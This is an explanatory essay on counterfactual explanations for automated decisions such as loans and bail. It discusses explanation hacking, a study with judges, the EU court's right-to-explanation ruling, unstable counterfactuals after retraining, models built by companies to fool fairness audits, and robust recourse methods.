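Some philosophers doubt that advice on how to reverse a decision should come first. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. Age weighed most in the decision, and the nearest counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if five to ten years younger. Another is that the applicant would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. A bank that wants to give practical advice will send the second. It is true, and the applicant can act on it, but it conceals the main reason for the refusal and therefore a possible ground for complaint.

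They compared this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because he had used illegally flammable materials. He could truthfully tell his tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had put fountains along the walls instead of furniture. Such advice makes the person who suffered the outcome look responsible for it. A complicated model may also have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, so a company can search until it finds one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh called this "explanation hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary their analysis until a result looks statistically significant. They recommended that developers commit in advance to a method of choosing counterfactuals.

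Those who put recourse first argue that people need to know how to reverse decisions in order to plan their lives. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh replied that it also helps people to know which options are closed to them. The 65-year-old, for example, might then try another bank instead of saving to satisfy this one. They wanted every decision to come with an explanation of its central reasons, and any further practical advice to be labelled a recommendation.

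It is hard to say which reasons are central. In the loan example, age both has the most weight and gives the nearest counterfactual, but these can be different features. In the three-feature example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the feature with the largest weight made no difference to the decision. Someone has to define "central", and a lender that chooses its own definition regains some of the freedom that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh wanted to take away. They left the method for identifying central reasons to future research and conceded that counterfactuals might be the wrong tool for it.

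### An experiment with judges

Supporters of counterfactuals often point out that people reason this way naturally. Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested counterfactuals on judges in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) and got a discouraging result. They recruited eight sitting judges from two US states, with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which gives points for nine facts about a defendant, including age and previous failures to appear in court, and helps judges decide whom to release before trial.

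The researchers invented defendants modelled on real cases from Iowa. Each judge read a defendant's details and the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge how changing one fact about the defendant would have changed the recommendation, and asked whether the judge wanted to reconsider. The interviews lasted about an hour, and judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

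The counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they ignored the changes, even with coaching, because they saw their job as judging the actual person before them. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped that a judge who saw a recommendation flip after a tiny change would trust it less, but the judges did not use the counterfactuals this way. The researchers suggested that legal training was the cause, since judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but not what would follow if the defendant had lived a different life.

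Eight judges are a small sample, although their reactions were very consistent. The result is evidence against giving counterfactuals to officials who use a model's advice, but it is much weaker evidence against the Oxford proposal, which was meant for the people affected by decisions. A refused applicant has an obvious reason to care how the decision could have gone differently, which a judge deciding about somebody else may lack. The study does not support Rudin's alternative either, since the Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system and the judges gave mixed reasons for following or ignoring its recommendations.

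### The right to an explanation in EU law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled part of the legal dispute from which the Oxford proposal arose. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

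An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. The Oxford group had denied in 2017 that this right existed. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet the duty, because neither is concise and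 intelligible.

The court then came close to recommending counterfactuals. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, but left that decision to the judges there. The ruling therefore went against the Oxford group on whether the right exists, but was fairly favourable to its proposal for satisfying it. A single counterfactual about income might still fall short, because it would not tell CK which other data the company had used. A list of those data and several counterfactuals looks safer.

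Rudin had worried that European law might accept explanations that were not faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" in the judgment partly address this concern, and a company would find it hard to defend a surrogate that relied on different features. The judgment does not require interpretable models, though a lender using a short table of points would find it easier to comply.

The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An official who has the protected information may also be able to check whether the explanation is accurate.

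The GDPR may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. The two sides will then negotiate a final text. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have already used the GDPR's right of access, which CK also relied on, to defend their rights at work.

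## Unstable and manipulated counterfactuals

A company can run the altered data through its real model, so a counterfactual can be true of the procedure the company actually applied, as the Court of Justice requires. But it may still be a bad guide for the applicant, because a much smaller change might also have worked or the company may have changed its model by the time the applicant returns. Both problems happen by accident, but a company can also deliberately build a model that hides the smaller change.

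### Similar people, different advice

The Oxford search can stop at a local minimum and miss the smallest change to the applicant's data that would alter the decision. The program adjusts the data in small steps to reduce the sum it minimises, and stops when no small step reduces it further, even though another version of the data may give a lower sum.

Suppose a lender's model approves loans of up to £5,000 and loans of £12,000 or more, the latter because large borrowers in its records usually offered security. Between these amounts the score is lowest at £8,000 and rises steadily on either side. One applicant asks for £7,900. A search that starts from her data and follows the rising score moves down to £5,000, and the lender tells her to ask for £2,900 less. Another applicant with the same record asks for £8,100. The search moves up to £12,000, and the lender tells him to ask for £3,900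 more, although a smaller change, asking for £3,100 less, would also have worked. Both explanations are true, but two people whose requests differ by £200 receive opposite advice.

The repeated random starts that Wachter and colleagues used would probably fix the problem in this example, which has only two valleys. A neural network with dozens of features can have far more, and repeated searches may miss the deepest one.

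### The likeness to adversarial examples

The mathematics used to find counterfactuals also produces adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker can change a photograph so little that people barely notice, yet the classifier assigns it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues themselves noted the likeness and called such an alteration "a counterfactual by a different name".

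The Oxford group noted that attackers usually make small changes to many features, whereas the group's distance function favours changes to a few. They also suspected that adversarial images succeed because they lie slightly outside the space of real images. A counterfactual therefore has to describe a world that is possible as well as close. They wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for images.

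Loan data can cause the same problem. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, gave the example of a 36-year-old who had three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late, and whom a credit model had turned down. A program that looked for the nearest point the model would approve proposed tiny changes to every feature it could alter, including 4.08 payments more than 90 days late and −0.13 property loans, which nobody could achieve. Another program, the actionable recourse method of Ustun and colleagues, kept to whole numbers, but it recommended one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late, which would require the borrower to pay later.

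Even when a counterfactual's values are sensible, the model may approve it because of an accident of training. A model returns a decision for every possible input, including combinations of values that no past borrower had, and it may approve small pockets of these for no good reason. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, called a counterfactual in such a pocket "unjustified". A counterfactual is justified if it can be changed gradually into a real training case that the model classified correctly, without the model's decision changing along the way.

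To look for pockets, they generated many artificial cases around each real one, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome. They linked neighbouring cases that received the same decision, then checked whether each linked group connected to a real case. Between 29% and 81% of the people or objects they examined had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the data and the model. The highest figure came from ProPublica's data on reoffending.

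The risk of receiving an unjustified counterfactual was much lower. Laugel and colleagues ran three existing search methods on the most vulnerable cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, at least 94% of the results were still justified, though the figure fell to 63% on a small dataset about iris flowers. They did not test the Oxford method, and they noted that some models, such as logistic regression, have no pockets. An unjustified counterfactual is still true, since the model would approve that applicant. But the lender has no evidence that such people repay, and its next model may not contain the same pocket.

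### Retraining and equally accurate models

Barocas and colleagues had worried that lenders would retrain their models while applicants were still following the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often the advice fails after retraining. They trained a model, generated counterfactuals for the people it decided against, and trained a second model of the same type on different data. Then they counted the counterfactuals the second model rejected.

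One test used bail records from 1978 for the first model and from 1980 for the second. With logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, 98% of the Oxford method's counterfactuals failed under the second model, although both models were about 95% accurate. With the larger of two neural networks, only 0.13% failed. A simple, accurate model is therefore not necessarily safer when a model is retrained. Counterfactuals from a causal method can also fail, as nearly all of them did for one type of model after a correction to German credit data.

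These extremes are less surprising when one considers where the smallest change leaves an applicant, which is right on the boundary between refusal and approval. If the new model is slightly stricter, the lender refuses everyone who followed the advice exactly. If it is slightly more lenient, they all pass. Rawal and colleagues argued more generally that the cheaper the recourse, the more likely it is to fail. They also derived a formula for a simple case, in which the boundary is straight and moves a distance δ against the applicants. The share of counterfactuals that fail is

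1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the counterfactuals clear the old boundary. Suppose they clear it by £2,000 of income on average and the lender raises its requirement by £1,000. Then 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, fail. If they clear it by £10,000 on average, only about 10% fail. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at each step, which real programs need not satisfy, but a wider margin should help in any case.

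Advice can also fail without any new data, because models with similar error rates can decide the same case differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues, one of whom worked at the German credit bureau Schufa, studied this effect, called predictive multiplicity, which Rudin had used to argue that accurate interpretable models probably exist. They generated counterfactuals for one credit model and tested them on others with similar error rates. Advice that resembled the records of real, successful borrowers usually carried over better than advice that minimised the change to the applicant's data. They did not test the Oxford method, but it also minimises the change.

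Realistic advice requires people to change more. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the change it requires is less than twice the smallest change that would alter the decision. A geometric argument makes this plausible. The counterfactual that requires the smallest change may be unrealistic, but the realistic case nearest to it can be no further away than the applicant, who is herself a realistic case. If the model approves that nearest case, she can reach it by way of the counterfactual, and the total distance is at most twice the smallest change. In practice, a program has to estimate which cases are realistic, so the required change is likely to be larger.

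### Models built to pass an audit

A dishonest company can also exploit local minima. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, imagined an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing how much people in two groups must change, on average, to obtain recourse. A lender's model fails the audit if it requires much larger changes from women than from men. The company wants to pass while still requiring smaller changes from men.

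The researchers built neural networks that make this manipulation possible. When the search starts from people's real data, it finds a distant counterfactual for both groups, so the auditor sees that both need similarly large changes. When it starts from slightly altered data, it finds a much nearer one. The company alters the data only for the group it favours. In one illustration, changing a male loan applicant's age by half a year was enough.

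"Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated" tested four search methods: the Oxford method, a variant with a different penalty on changes, a method that steers towards typical cases, and DiCE, a program by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan that generates several counterfactuals at once. One dataset described communities across the United States, and the models predicted whether each had violent crime. The favoured group consisted of communities without a Black majority.

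With the Oxford method, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the tiny alteration, the distance for the favoured group fell to 1.8, a 20-fold reduction. The model was 80.9% accurate, against 81.2% for an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not have aroused suspicion. With the other three methods, the reductions were between about twofold and fivefold. DiCE hid the difference between the groups less well, because the auditor would have seen distances of 49.6 and 42.6.

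On German credit data, where men were the favoured group, the cuts were about twofold across the methods. Slack and colleagues thought the difference from the crime data was probably due to the number of features. The search could change only seven features in the credit data, compared with 99 in the crime data, which left less room to hide a nearby valley.

The manipulation works only if the company knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues considered this realistic because agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. They tested only neural networks, so the manipulation may not work on a short list of rules. It also depends on a search that improves its answer in small steps, so the result doesn't cover methods that find the exact closest counterfactual. An auditor could also collect the explanations that customers actually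 received, which would show the favoured group's easier recourse even if the auditor's own search missed it.

This makes the auditor's own search go wrong, whereas in explanation hacking a company picks whichever true counterfactual suits it. Explanation hacking needs no special model, and an auditor with access to the model can search for the counterfactuals the company left out. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's remedy, committing in advance to a method of choosing counterfactuals, would restrict the company's choice of explanations. But if the auditor adopted the same method, the company would know which search to prepare for.

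### Defences and what they cost

The 20-fold figure came from searches that started at each community's own data. When Slack and colleagues started from a random point, which is closer to the Oxford procedure, the reduction was 4.3-fold. Keeping the best of several random starts should weaken the manipulation further. Adding random noise to the data before the search worked best, leaving only a 1.2-fold reduction. It also lowered the size of the change that the auditor's search found for majority-Black communities to 11.7.

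Adding noise to the search would not reduce the accuracy of an honest lender's model, because the model makes the same predictions wherever the search starts. Slack and colleagues described lower accuracy as a drawback of adding noise, but the model that was only 75.3% accurate had been built to manipulate the noisy search. The loss may even help an auditor, since a company that rigs its model against a noisy search may end up with a noticeably less accurate one.

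They also found that limiting the search to fewer features weakened the manipulation with little effect on accuracy, but this leaves applicants fewer ways to obtain a better decision. Cutting the number of adjustable settings in the network to a quarter also weakened the manipulation, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

Noise does not protect counterfactuals against retraining. Researchers have developed robust counterfactuals for this purpose, which should stay valid when the model or the person's data changes slightly. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, apparently the first method designed to withstand changes in the model. ROAR looks for changes to the applicant's data that would produce the desired decision under both the present model and a range of possible future ones.

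*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) lists two other goals that researchers call robustness. The first is that similar people should receive similar advice, which the applicants who asked for £7,900 and £8,100 did not. The second is that advice should still work if someone falls slightly short of it, for example by reaching an income of £44,500 instead of £45,000.

Robust counterfactuals tend to require larger changes. If an income of £45,000 would be enough for approval under the current model, a cautious lender might recommend £48,000. An applicant who reaches £48,000 has a better chance of approval after retraining, but if the model stays the same, the last £3,000 was unnecessary. Some applicants could reach £45,000 but not £48,000. The lender could reasonably state both figures and explain that the higher one allows for changes in its model.

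*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) addresses the problem of equally accurate models by balancing several goals in one search. Altmeyer's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* (2026), describes the same conflict that Pawelczyk and colleagues found. Realistic counterfactuals, which earlier research had linked to robustness, lie further from the applicant's own data.

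Altmeyer also warned that a program can usually generate realistic counterfactuals even for a fragile, badly trained model, and so make people trust the model too much. He wanted explanations to reflect what the model had learned, and proposed using them during training so that the model would come to support realistic ones. This addresses the model's flaws instead of hiding them through the search for counterfactuals, but it does not eliminate them. In Altmeyer's assessment, which is not a mathematical proof, truly robust deep learning "remains unattainable", even for networks that count as shallow today, and so do completely reliable explanations for large enough models.

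Altmeyer also finds that minimising the change each person must make ignores the harm that following the advice can do to others. For example, if many applicants make the smallest change that gets them a loan and some then default, a lender that retrains its model on their records may become stricter with later applicants, which can help make the next round of advice fail.

### Counterfactuals as promises

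A lender could also accept the risk that retraining its model will change the decision. Wachter and colleagues suggested that organisations "could contractually agree" to give people the better decision if they met the terms of a counterfactual within a set time. They also mentioned freezing the model for an individual, so that the same standard would apply to the next application. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that £45,000 would have been enough and gives her a year to reach it. If she does, she gets the loan, even if the lender's new model would refuse her.

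This handles retraining better than a robust counterfactual does, because the applicant does not have to guard against changes that only the lender controls. It would also fill a gap that Pawelczyk and colleagues saw in 2020, when they knew of no legal framework for people whose recommended changes became more demanding after an update.

This certainty costs the lender money if its new model is better at predicting defaults, because it will have to make some loans that it now expects to lose money on. A time limit reduces the cost, and the lender could estimate the rest by checking how many earlier counterfactuals its past updates would have invalidated. It might also protect itself by promising a loan only at £48,000, which would shift part of the burden back to applicants.

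Whether the promise protects an applicant also depends on its wording. The applicant who changed jobs for an extra £10,000 lost the points for her time in the old job. A promise that depended only on her income would have protected her, but one that required all her other data to stay the same would not. Lenders might resist a promise based only on income, since an applicant could raise her income while taking on large debts. A workable contract would have to specify which other changes cancel the promise.

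Promises also would not correct the unfairness of a model like the ones Slack and colleagues built. Even if the company honoured every counterfactual it issued, one group would still have to make far larger changes than the other.
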